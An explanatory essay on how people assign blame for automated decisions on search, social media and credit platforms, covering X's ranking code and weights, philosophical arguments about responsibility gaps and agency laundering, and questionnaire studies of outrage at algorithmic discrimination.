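# Blaming the algorithm for company decisions: how people assign responsibility on search, social media and credit platforms

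## How platforms make decisions and what it means to blame the algorithm

Search engines, social networks and lenders use software to decide which result comes first, how many people see a post and how much a customer may borrow. Employees do not review most of these decisions individually. When a decision does harm or seems unfair, people often say that "the algorithm" made it. Company staff sometimes say so too. Customers reported hearing this from staff during the 2019 dispute over Apple Card credit limits, which were lower for some wives than for their husbands.

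Blaming the algorithm is partly right, since a computer did calculate the result. But the company that put the system into use, its deployer, chose what to calculate and what to do with the answer. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have therefore asked whether talk of "the algorithm" reduces the blame a company receives, and whether it changes what the company has to answer for. Their worry is misattribution, or assigning an outcome to the wrong cause. To identify misattribution, people need to know how the decision was made.

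### The choices behind an automated decision

A ranking algorithm is a program that scores and orders items using goals and weights that the company sets. A search engine scores pages by how well they seem to fit a query, and a social network scores posts by how a particular user will probably react. A lender's system follows similar steps for one applicant at a time. A statistical model uses the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely the applicant is to miss payments, and a formula calculates a credit limit from that risk, income and existing debts.

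X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow a decision there in unusual detail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a paying subscriber's reply on its way to a user who does not follow the subscriber. The software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts for the user's feed and discards those older than 48 hours. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each post, such as the chance that the user will like it or repost it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Under the default settings, it then multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the user does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56 percent of the original score. If X has switched them on, further filters remove posts that Grok, the company's language model, has labelled as spam, gore,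 adult or violent.

Someone at X chose 48 hours rather than 72, and 0.75 rather than 0.9. But models learn the 15 probabilities from records of how users engaged with past tweets, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained after the first code release in 2023. It is partly true to say that the algorithm decided, because no engineer specifies that one reply belongs above another.

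People still choose what the models are used for. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. Companies have tested alternatives and measured their drawbacks. When Facebook gave some users a feed closer to chronological order, their time on the site fell by 3 percent in ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended.

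People also choose what the models learn from. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how YouTube built a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to find "borderline" videos that break no rule but that the company would rather not recommend. YouTube paid thousands of raters to judge videos using Google's manual for raters of search results, then trained the classifier to imitate their verdicts. The classifier therefore judges new videos by extrapolating from the verdicts of people whom the company paid and instructed.

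A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which the company acts on it. According to Gillespie, Facebook seems to use the same classifiers both to remove the highest-scoring posts and to show the ones just below to fewer people. A lender also sets a threshold when it refuses applicants above a certain risk. A stricter threshold catches more bad cases but also more innocent ones, so the company has to decide which error it would rather avoid. It can also apply different rules to different audiences. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post about the code that X released in August 2026, counted 26 checks that X applies to posts from strangers but not to posts from accounts the user follows. X can therefore show a post to the author's followers and hide it from everybody else.

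Executives also set written policies that determine what the software does to posts, whatever the models have learned. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would cut back the automated detection and demotion of posts. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) lists this among several changes that Meta made at once. Staff can also overrule a model directly, by exempting an account, raising one customer's limit or blocking a search term. Gillespie writes that Tumblr, a blogging site, once let users post pornographic images and tag them "#porn", but returned no results to anyone who searched for the tag.

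The last choice is whether a person reviews the case before the decision, only after a complaint, or not at all. This choice strongly affects how long a mistake lasts. Blackwell reports that outsourced moderators on the large platforms review hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, and that users have few ways to contest the result.

### One changed number

Suppose a feed scores each post by adding the probability that a user will click on it to *w* times the probability that the user will reshare it:

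score = P(click) + *w* × P(reshare)

| | P(click) | P(reshare) | Score with *w* = 1 | Score with *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Post A leads when *w* = 1, but post B leads once *w* passes 4/3, so it leads when *w* = 5. The model and its predictions about the user are the same in both columns, and the order changed only because a person changed *w*. If the author of post A asks why it sank, "the algorithm ranked it lower" is true but doesn't tell her that a person made that change.

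*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) shows the same collection of real tweets ranked with two different sets of weights. One set favours achievement and dominance, the other favours humility, and different tweets appear at the top of each feed.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the machine's role from the company's. They argue that estimating how users will react is forecasting, while setting how much each reaction counts is "a judgment made by the platform". In 2023 Twitter gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. X, formerly Twitter, had cut the reply to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026.

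People don't set every weight directly, though. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a study of Instagram's feed, describes an automatic optimiser that tunes the weights against a few metrics. Nobody at Instagram may have chosen a particular weight, but somebody chose the metrics that determine what the weight is meant to achieve.

On X, the numbers look more as if people set them by hand. Peter Mick, a user who reviews each code release with the help of an AI model, tracked the penalty for posts that a user will probably mark "not interested". In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reports a penalty of 43.2 in August 2026, 47.52 in late September, 52.272 in mid-October and 55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly ten percent each, which an optimiser would be unlikely to produce. However, this is one user's reading of the code.

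### Four causes that look alike from outside

Suppose the feed runs with *w* = 5, so that post B normally leads, and one morning its author finds it below post A. Any of these events would have put it there:

| What happened | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| The company halves every score that B's author gets | 0.20 | 0.155 |
| The company lowers *w* to 1 because it wants more clicks | 0.12 | 0.11 |
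| The model has wrongly learned that posts in B's dialect get few reshares, and predicts 0.02 for B where 0.05 is right | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The reshare predictor breaks down and returns zero for every post | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The author sees the same thing each time, but the company's part in it varies a great deal.

Halving her scores is a deliberate rule, so the company meant post B to rank lower and owes her a reason. Bekavac and Mayer found similar rules that raised scores in the 2023 code. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for users who did not. The reason for a rule can also come from outside the company. JOPR found a filter that keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, with the Brazilian statute copied into a comment above the code. X wrote that filter, but anyone who objects to it is also objecting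 to a decision by the legislature.

Lowering *w* is a choice of goal, and nobody made it to demote post B. But anyone who makes reshares count for less can foresee that posts people like to pass on will rank lower. How responsible the company is depends on what it knew or could easily have found out. Sometimes there is a clear record of what a company knew. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts the closer these come to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Gillespie objects that Zuckerberg presented this as a fact of human nature, which let Facebook offer a remedy without admitting that it had contributed to the problem. A later Stanford-led study of X had a similar result. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the feed treats outrage as interest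 and fills with posts that provoke it. A company that ranks by engagement should now be able to foresee this effect.

A platform's choice of formula may also matter more than the weights in it, and be less visible. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it on tweets from the 2024 American election. Tweets linking to unreliable sites drew relatively many reposts and few replies, and because the formula adds everything up, the reposts could make up for the missing replies. Li and Gao tried 2,083 other ways to set the weights, and about three quarters of them increased the advantage of unreliable sites. A different formula, which holds a post back until the model predicts enough replies and quotations, reduced it. These results come from simulations, not measurements of the live feed. If they are right, critics who ask X only about its weights should be asking about its formula.

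The dialect error is model behaviour that nobody foresaw. The company's responsibility for it depends on how it tested the model before release and whether it monitored the results afterwards. Language models make such cases harder to recognise. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's ranking code receives labels such as "slop" and "low quality" from Grok, and that the release does not define them. If Grok labels a harmless post as spam, an outsider cannot tell whether it followed an instruction from X or made an error that X did not foresee. Once the company has learned of the dialect error and left it in place, the error becomes a side effect that the company accepts.

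A technical breakdown usually produces a result that nobody, including the company, wanted. The company still decided how much to spend on tests and backups, and fixing the breakdown is its job.

### Causing, blame, accountability and liability

To cause an outcome is to make a difference to it. The company caused post B to lose the top spot, because B would have stayed there if the company had kept *w* at 5. Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong, and it usually depends on what they knew, intended and could have prevented. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and put it right. Legal liability exists where a particular law allows a court or regulator to impose a consequence such as damages, a fine or an order to change the system.

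Blame, legal liability and the duty to explain and fix a problem do not always go together. A company whose data centre floods may deserve little blame for the outage, yet it still owes its users an explanation and a working service. A platform may deserve plenty of blame for making a lawful post hard to find without saying so, even if it broke no law. If a lender's neutral-looking rule rejects far more women than men, the result is what lawyers call disparate impact. Where the law forbids that, the lender can be liable even though nobody there meant any harm.

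A company's legal liability may not cover the conduct people object to, as X's blue checkmark shows. The badge once marked accounts that Twitter had verified. Later anyone could buy it, and in 2023 buyers' posts also received ranking boosts by factors of 4 and 2. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of EU law, which concerned the badge's deceptive design, the company's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the decision did not concern ranking, so X was not fined for spreading some people's posts further because they paid, though one may still blame it for that.

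If nobody intended an outcome, that may be a good defence against anger, but the platform is still accountable for it. It should still give the person who wrote post B an explanation and fix the broken predictor.

### Misattribution in two directions

People can attribute a company's decision to an algorithm. If a manager lowers *w* and the person who wrote post B blames "the algorithm", the company escapes blame it deserves. Ordinary phrasing encourages this. Moon (2026) reported a change to how X orders replies under the headline *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, which describes the change as the algorithm's action, while the summary beneath it says that X "made a tweak".

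People can also mistake a fault or an ordinary result for a deliberate act by the company. The author makes this mistake if she concludes that the platform is punishing her when the reshare predictor has failed or users simply preferred post A. TikTok users made it when they took an outage for political censorship. The company is then wrongly blamed for punishment or censorship, though it may deserve blame for something else.

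The same lack of information encourages both errors. Gillespie observes that a deleted post leaves a visible gap, but a post with reduced reach leaves no trace, and there is no normal reach to compare it with. Users who suspect a shadowban, a cut in visibility that the platform does not tell them about, are therefore guessing. Platforms do make such cuts, so the suspicion is hard to dismiss, even though users cannot easily confirm it.

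X has tried to narrow the gap. Social Media Today reported that in August 2026 X released the code that affects a post's visibility and began testing a tool that shows some users which labels on their accounts or posts might limit their reach. The author of post B could use such a tool to find out whether X had put a restrictive label on her account, but not whether the model had misjudged her dialect. She would also have to trust that X runs the code it published.

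## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible for a machine's decision

Suppose the model misjudged the dialect of post B, and nobody at the company intended or noticed the error. Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible for it, because nobody controlled what the model learned. Others think somebody is responsible, usually the company, and that calling the error a machine's decision makes this harder to see. A company that answers a complaint with "nobody could have predicted this" is relying on the first argument.

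### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that, as computers took over more tasks, fewer people would answer for the resulting harm. She named four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applied them to machine learning. Nissenbaum borrowed her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in what they did.

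The problem of "many hands" is that the cause of an error is hard to find when many people build a system. A company's programmers each write one part, the parts depend on software from elsewhere, and sometimes the hardware fails. Machine learning adds more people. One group defines the task and gathers the data, another trains the model, a third monitors it, and many teams start from a general-purpose model that a different company trained. If the error about post B's dialect began in another company's data, the platform's own engineers may not know who made it. Cooper and colleagues consider this a hard technical problem that can be solved.

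Calling errors "bugs" hides the fault behind them, because programmers have long described bugs as inevitable. This is partly true of statistical models, and developers usually distrust one that scores 100 percent in tests. Using the computer as a scapegoat hides the people who should answer for its decisions. People blame the computer because it does work that a responsible person used to do, and they would have blamed that person. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped to cause the death but intended nothing. The last barrier is "ownership without liability", in which software companies claim strong property rights in their products but refuse, in their terms of service, to answer for the damage.

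Developers can combine these excuses. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 percent accuracy, as its developers promised. If a patient complains about a missed tumour, the developers can say the system is performing as expected. If she replies that an average does not excuse her case, they can call it a bug. Either way, they avoid saying who decided that 94 percent was good enough.

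Cooper and colleagues also object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it treats the algorithm as the accountable party instead of its developers, owners and operators. Gillespie's 2016 essay "Algorithm" had made a related point about the word itself. People use it as shorthand for a whole arrangement of code, data and staff, which obscures the staff's role and helps companies that want to distance themselves from a result.

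Nissenbaum thought that some people were responsible but were hard to identify. She traced this difficulty to the way companies produce and sell software, which can change. One remedy that Cooper and colleagues favour is strict liability, under which a company pays for a harm whether or not anyone proves that it was at fault. A victim would then no longer have to work out which of the many people involved made the mistake.

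### Matthias's argument from control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes a stronger claim: with some machines there is nobody to find. His argument has five steps.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator can predict what it will do from the manual, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
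3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over what it does, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do their work.

Matthias concludes that learning machines will do a growing amount of harm for which no person is responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap.

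One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and her company loses money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the elevator had changed its settings since leaving the factory. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child. Matthias stresses that some of these systems learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work. Society already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. He expects learning machines to make such cases common.

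The third step is hard to deny, and today's much larger models make it more plausible than it was in 2004. The fourth is weaker, because a person can lack control over a particular event and still control the risk of it. For example, someone who lets an aggressive dog loose beside a playground cannot predict which child it will bite. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he sets that aside as "a different point".

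### Danaher's retribution gap

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, asks what happens to people's anger if Matthias is right. He argues that people who see a harm look for somebody who deserves punishment, so as robots cause more and more harm, people will want to punish the robots or whoever made them. He also argues that neither will usually deserve it. A robot lacks the beliefs and intentions that make punishment fitting. Its makers deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were reckless or were grossly negligent, and a robot that learns may do things they had no reason to expect. Large teams also divide any remaining blame into small shares. People will therefore want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

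Danaher separates this from the question of who pays. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate a victim even if nobody did wrong. Punishment is harder to reassign because, on the retributive view, a person must deserve it. Danaher fears that people will pick scapegoats or lose faith in the law when courts convict nobody. He also sees an opportunity for those who want to base punishment on preventing harm.

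A believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but the gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment that would be just, so his argument depends on a claim about psychology as well as one about ethics.

### Replies from critics of the gap

Much of the debate has been about weapons. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Robert Sparrow gave the fullest version of the argument in 2007, when he objected to autonomous weapons because nobody would be responsible for what they did. Johannes Himmelreich replied in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander who decides whether to send the weapon out controls whether it does harm, even if she does not choose each target. This reply also applies well to business, where an executive decides whether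 to launch a product.

Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that complexity alone never creates a responsibility gap. In her view, people work out who will answer for a technology while they develop it, so a gap appears only if they accept a system for which nobody answers. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that no such gap exists, because holding others responsible is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. But Matthias was worried about fairness, and people's ability to adapt their practices does not show that the person they pick deserves to be held responsible.

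Part of that worry disappears if people know the rules beforehand. Danaher discusses a proposal to give a company's senior managers "command responsibility" for its robots, as officers have for their troops. Managers would know the terms when they entered the business, and could test the robots more carefully or build in an off switch. Danaher warns that a strict rule can punish the innocent, as many believe happened to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. An American tribunal had him executed for his troops' crimes although he had allegedly lost contact with them. A second danger is that harsh rules might delay inventions that save lives. A third is that they are hard to apply to loose networks of developers with nobody in charge, although Meta and Google can't make this objection because they have chief executives.

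Other philosophers distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In accountability gaps, nobody can explain a decision to the person it affected or to the public. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm. Matthias's argument concerns culpability. A platform that cannot explain why post B sank has an accountability gap, which better records might close.

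IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the gap also depends on how independent the machine is. Under one definition it discusses, a robot is strongly autonomous if it can act for its own reasons and in light of its own experience. A feed that multiplies predictions by weights its owner chose is far from meeting that definition.

### Whether the gap reaches companies

Matthias and Danaher focus on a single unexpected action and on the programmer, manufacturer or operator behind it. A platform or lender, by contrast, chose to use the system, usually knowing that the company could not predict every result. That knowledge gave the company a reason to test and monitor the system. Matthias's footnote is also compatible with holding the company responsible for choosing to use it.

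Scale also weakens the argument. A company that makes the same decision millions of times largely chooses its error rate when it sets a threshold, and it can measure the result. Matthias rejects the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict averages, because a good average does not prevent a particular error. That is a fair answer about one stranded executive, but a weaker one about millions of decisions. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a company's alleged knowledge of its error rate. Families of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used a program called nH Predict to refuse care that physicians had approved, knew that 90 percent of the refusals were wrong, and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision.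 If the families are right, the company is still responsible, even though nobody could predict the program's answer for a given patient.

The responsibility gap also doesn't cover most of what happens on a feed. Only one of the four events that could have pushed post B down, the dialect error, fits Matthias's description, and it no longer fits once the company knows about the error or should have found it.

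Matthias's claim that society cannot manage without learning machines is also much less convincing for a social network than for a Mars vehicle, because a platform can show posts in chronological order. Facebook found that users spent less time on the platform when their feed was close to chronological. That gives the company a commercial reason to keep a learning system, but it doesn't make one necessary.

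Danaher's argument is more convincing because it concerns punishment. A company may be responsible for a harm even though no single employee was reckless, and fining the company may not satisfy anybody. He recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks. For platforms and lenders, the plausible gap is therefore a shortage of individuals who deserve severe punishment, though the company must still explain itself and pay.

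This assumes that a company can be responsible at all, which some philosophers dispute. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, think it probably can, because people resent groups as well as individuals and it makes sense to ask a group for its reasons. If they are wrong, and responsibility really belongs to the company's members, the members have to answer for its decisions.

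### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues focus mainly on how a company avoids answering for its decisions. They call this agency laundering, after money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with income from a legitimate business. In their first example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee, knowing that all its members want the subject gone, and then tells the angry teachers that the committee decided.

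On their view, this is wrong because the teachers can no longer ask for her real reasons. Someone who is responsible for something owes others an account of it, and she has given them an account of the committee instead. It would not have been laundering if she had set up the committee because she believed in democratic government, even if the same people had reached the same decision.

Rubel and colleagues set five conditions for agency laundering and apply them to a 2017 case. ProPublica, an American news organisation, found that Facebook let advertisers target users in a category called "Jew hater". The category had about 2,200 members, too few for an effective campaign, so Facebook's system suggested adding other categories, such as "Second Amendment".

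| Condition for agency laundering | Facebook's advertising categories |
|---|---|
| The company is morally responsible for some area of activity | Facebook runs the advertising system and already restricts some kinds of advertising |
| It gives a process part of the causal role in that area | An algorithm builds categories from users' profiles and suggests more of them |
| It presents the process, openly or by implication, as relevant, neutral or reliable | Facebook sells advertising on these categories with little human review, which implies that they are fit to use |
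| It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself | Attention goes to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to save on staff who could have checked the categories |
| It therefore fails to account properly for what happened | Facebook explained how the algorithm made the categories, but not why it let the system run with so little supervision |

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues believe her but find the answer inadequate, because Facebook still owed an explanation of its own choices. They add that Facebook's promise to fix the problem shows that the problem was within its control, but a company can often fix a fault that it could not have foreseen. Their case does not depend on this point, because Facebook could have been merely careless,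 or even blameless, and still have failed to explain its choices.

Almost any company that trusts software with part of its business meets the first three conditions, so the judgment depends on whether the company obscured its role and failed to account for the result. Two practices at the ride-hailing company Uber differ on this point. Uber reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goal, which may be manipulative, but it has openly said that it does so to keep them driving. It also tells drivers when it expects "surge" prices. Drivers who respond may find that the higher fares have disappeared, partly because so many drivers came. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues call the surge forecasts laundering, since Uber designed the pricing system and used the forecasts to attract the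 drivers.

A platform would do the same if it lowered *w* and let the author of post B think that the ranking only measures what users like. She might then complain about a prediction, when she should ask why the company now wants clicks more than reshares.

Companies can also use philosophical arguments to launder responsibility. If a dangerous robot toy injured someone and its maker said that machine learning is opaque and that the company could not have anticipated the injury, Rubel and colleagues would count that as laundering. They leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but they show that when a company claims to be in one, people should ask what it tested and why it sold the product.

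Laundering responsibility through an algorithm need not be deliberate. Johnston (2023) argues in *The Algorithm Decides* that it often happens when someone tries to explain a complicated system. An employee who tells a customer that "the algorithm" set her credit limit may be trying to help, but the customer is still left unsure whom to challenge.

### The moral crumple zone

The employee in that conversation also risks taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their press coverage, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator",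 as EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry, puts it.

This is compatible with Nissenbaum's fear that people would blame the computer, because both can happen. In both cases, the company escapes blame. Cooper and colleagues add "the human user as scapegoat" to her list, citing drivers who took the blame for crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

Lenders can put their staff in the same position. *The Moral Crumple Zone*, on the technology blog SmarterArticles (2026), describes interviews that Christine Lee and two colleagues held with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some of these jobs, the software approves or refuses a loan and the worker has to explain the result. One worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer", and another said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The interviews show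 how a worker can have to explain a decision that she had no power to change, but they cannot show how common this is because the researchers chose contrasting cases.

### AI agents and the uses of blame

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, make it more natural to speak of a machine's decisions. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) accepts that usage but argues that calling a system an agent "in no way shifts moral responsibility" away from humans. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) goes further, arguing that designing a machine in a way that encourages people to see it as a moral agent is itself a moral act. People blame a robot more readily if it looks human, and Danaher had already noted that this might tempt a manufacturer to give its robot a face to draw blame away from the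 company.

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of 29 experts on whether governance that treats agents as "autonomous decision makers" will fail. According to SmarterArticles, 72 percent agreed that it will. One of them, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, warned that such language helps companies and governments launder responsibility, describing the result as "the model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged". The accompanying article advised organisations to name an accountable human for every decision and to hold developers and deployers to account. SmarterArticles objects that companies will find it much easier to name someone than to follow the rest of the advice. Unless the named person can stop the agent, the company has only chosen in advance who will take the blame.

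Killoran and Park agree that a machine cannot be responsible and that "autonomous decision-making" can become a defence. But they think critics of scapegoating are too quick to dismiss the public's anger, which could help investigators. People who say they don't know how a system works are pointing to poor explanations. If people say they couldn't change its decision, the company has probably given the system too much authority. Those who say the system should never have allowed something are telling the company that it crossed a moral line.

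This is a sensible way to read complaints, as long as somebody checks them. TikTok users who mistook an outage for censorship were condemning something that had not happened. Their anger showed that they distrusted the company, but it would have misled anyone looking for the cause of the problem.

### Claims that need evidence

Several of these arguments rest on claims about how people react. Nissenbaum assumed that people who blame a computer tend to underestimate the human role. Danaher's retribution gap exists only if people still want punishment when a machine does the harm, and he cites psychological experiments as evidence that people usually punish according to what they think someone deserves. Rubel and colleagues say that Facebook obscured its role, but they do not test whether anyone was misled, and many people blamed Facebook.

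Philosophical arguments about whom people ought to blame can't establish whom they actually blame, which has to be observed. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) offers some evidence that people judge someone more leniently for a bad outcome if she delegated the task to a machine rather than to another person.

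## Questionnaire experiments on blame for people, machines and companies

Most of the evidence about whom people blame comes from vignette experiments. Participants read a short story in which something goes wrong, then rate how angry they are or how much they blame somebody. The researchers randomly vary a detail of the story, such as whether a person or a program made the decision. If two large groups read stories that differ only in that detail and give clearly different ratings, the detail is probably the reason. Researchers often express the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

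### Less outrage when a program discriminates

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* and based their main story on a real case. Amazon had developed a program that marked down job applicants whose résumés contained terms such as "women's chess club captain", though the company said it never used the program. In the story, a company called AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers, and an external audit finds out why. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had rated women lower than men, and the others read that a self-learning program called SigmaEvalu8 had done so.

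Among 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist was responsible and 61 when the program was (*d* = 0.42). Bigman and colleagues call this gap the algorithmic outrage deficit, though an average of 61 still indicates considerable anger.

The proposed explanation for the gap in outrage is that people are less inclined to think a program is motivated by prejudice. Participants also rated how far the specialist or the program was sexist, disliked women and did not want to hire them. The specialist averaged 75 and the program 59. The gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically. In a separate study of 230 people, participants also thought the program was more objective than the specialist (51 against 25). They considered its ratings less discriminatory (80 against 89), although it had treated women in the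 same way.

An initial sample of 240 people showed a difference in outrage that chance could have produced, and the researchers then registered a plan to recruit more. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely. However, the finding held under a stricter statistical test, and five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination gave consistent results. The smallest effect in those five (*d* = 0.26) came from a roughly representative British sample of about 1,500 people and the largest (*d* = 0.80) from a sample of 122, so the effect on the general public is probably at the lower end of that range.

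Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people as outraged when a program discriminates as when a person does. Bigman and colleagues asked 155 technology workers at five Norwegian companies to imagine the discrimination happening at their own firm. On a seven-point scale, their outrage averaged 6.6 for a person and 6.2 for a program. The gap was widest among those who said they knew most about AI and absent among those who said they knew least.

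The researchers tested the explanation more directly by changing what participants knew about the program's makers. The 783 participants, from the United States and Canada, again used a seven-point scale.

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A human resources specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| A program from a company known for treating women badly | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| A program whose makers the story did not describe | 4.20 | 5.52 |
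| A program from a company founded and run by women, with equal pay | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When participants were told that sexist programmers had made the program, they were about as outraged as they were at a human. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have carried their dislike of the software company over to its product. Either way, the program did the same thing in all three versions, and people judged it by who had made it. A company could therefore reduce outrage by publicising how diverse its engineers are, without changing what its software does to applicants.

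Bigman and colleagues do not call the deficit irrational. A program doesn't dislike women, so it makes sense to be less angry with it than with a bigot. But that doesn't mean nobody at AeonTech did anything wrong. Somebody there put the program into use, and we can't tell from the story whether anyone tested it first.

### From the program to the company

Four of the eight studies also included questions about the company, and their results differed. In one, 458 participants rated their outrage at AeonTech twice, first after learning only whether a program or a specialist had screened the applications, and again after learning about the discrimination. At first, outrage averaged 24 in the program group and 11 in the specialist group. The second averages were 65 and 60, a difference that chance could explain. Outrage rose less in the program group, by 41 points instead of 49, but only because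 that group started out angrier. Using the program did not leave participants less angry with the company in the end.

In another study, 211 participants compared two companies, one that used a program and one that used a specialist. When both discriminated, participants judged the company with the program slightly less harshly (54 against 60 on a scale that combined blame, punishment and anger). When both hired unusually many women, the company with the program also got less credit (42 against 51). Companies seem to get less blame for bad results and less praise for good ones when they use a program that appears to have no motive.

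*Thumbs Up or Down*, which reports eleven studies, found a similar loss of goodwill among the people a decision affects. Consumers were less pleased when an algorithm accepted their application than when a person did, which managers had not predicted. The difference was smaller for rejections. The proposed reason is that people take a human's approval as a compliment, but easily attribute a rejection to something outside themselves, whether a person or an algorithm made it. If so, a lender that automates its refusals is unlikely to face much less resentment from the applicants it refuses, even if onlookers are more forgiving.

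The largest effect on judgments of a company concerned legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination, and that such a claim requires proof of intent. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 when the specialist had discriminated and 49 when the program had (*d* = 0.61). This result fits the explanation about motive, but the question itself was almost entirely about motive. A claim of disparate impact, which does not depend on intent, might have produced a smaller gap.

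The Norwegian workers gave similar answers in both groups when asked whether their company should apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that people can feel less outrage about an outcome and still expect the company to put it right.

In marketing research, *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) examines how algorithm errors affect consumers' views of a brand. It cites a 2017 survey in which 78 percent of chief marketing officers worried that such errors could harm their brands. In the paper's eight experiments, consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. Participants thought the algorithm was less capable of intending and acting, so they held it less responsible and judged the brand less harshly.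 One experiment measured behavior, using real donations to charity.

This result is harder to reconcile with the AeonTech study in which outrage at the company was about equal. That study first drew attention to the company's choice to use a program, and many participants disliked that choice. A story that begins with the harm gives people less reason to think about who introduced the program. If this explains the difference, blaming an algorithm helps a company only as long as people overlook its decision to use one.

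### Programs that seem human

The advantage Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found for algorithms depends on the algorithm's features and its task. Consumers reacted more negatively to the brand when the algorithm had human features such as a name, used machine learning, performed a subjective task, or interacted with customers. Each of these makes people more likely to think of the program as having a mind. The comparison is with algorithms that lack these features, so it does not establish that a chatbot's mistake harms a brand more than an employee's.

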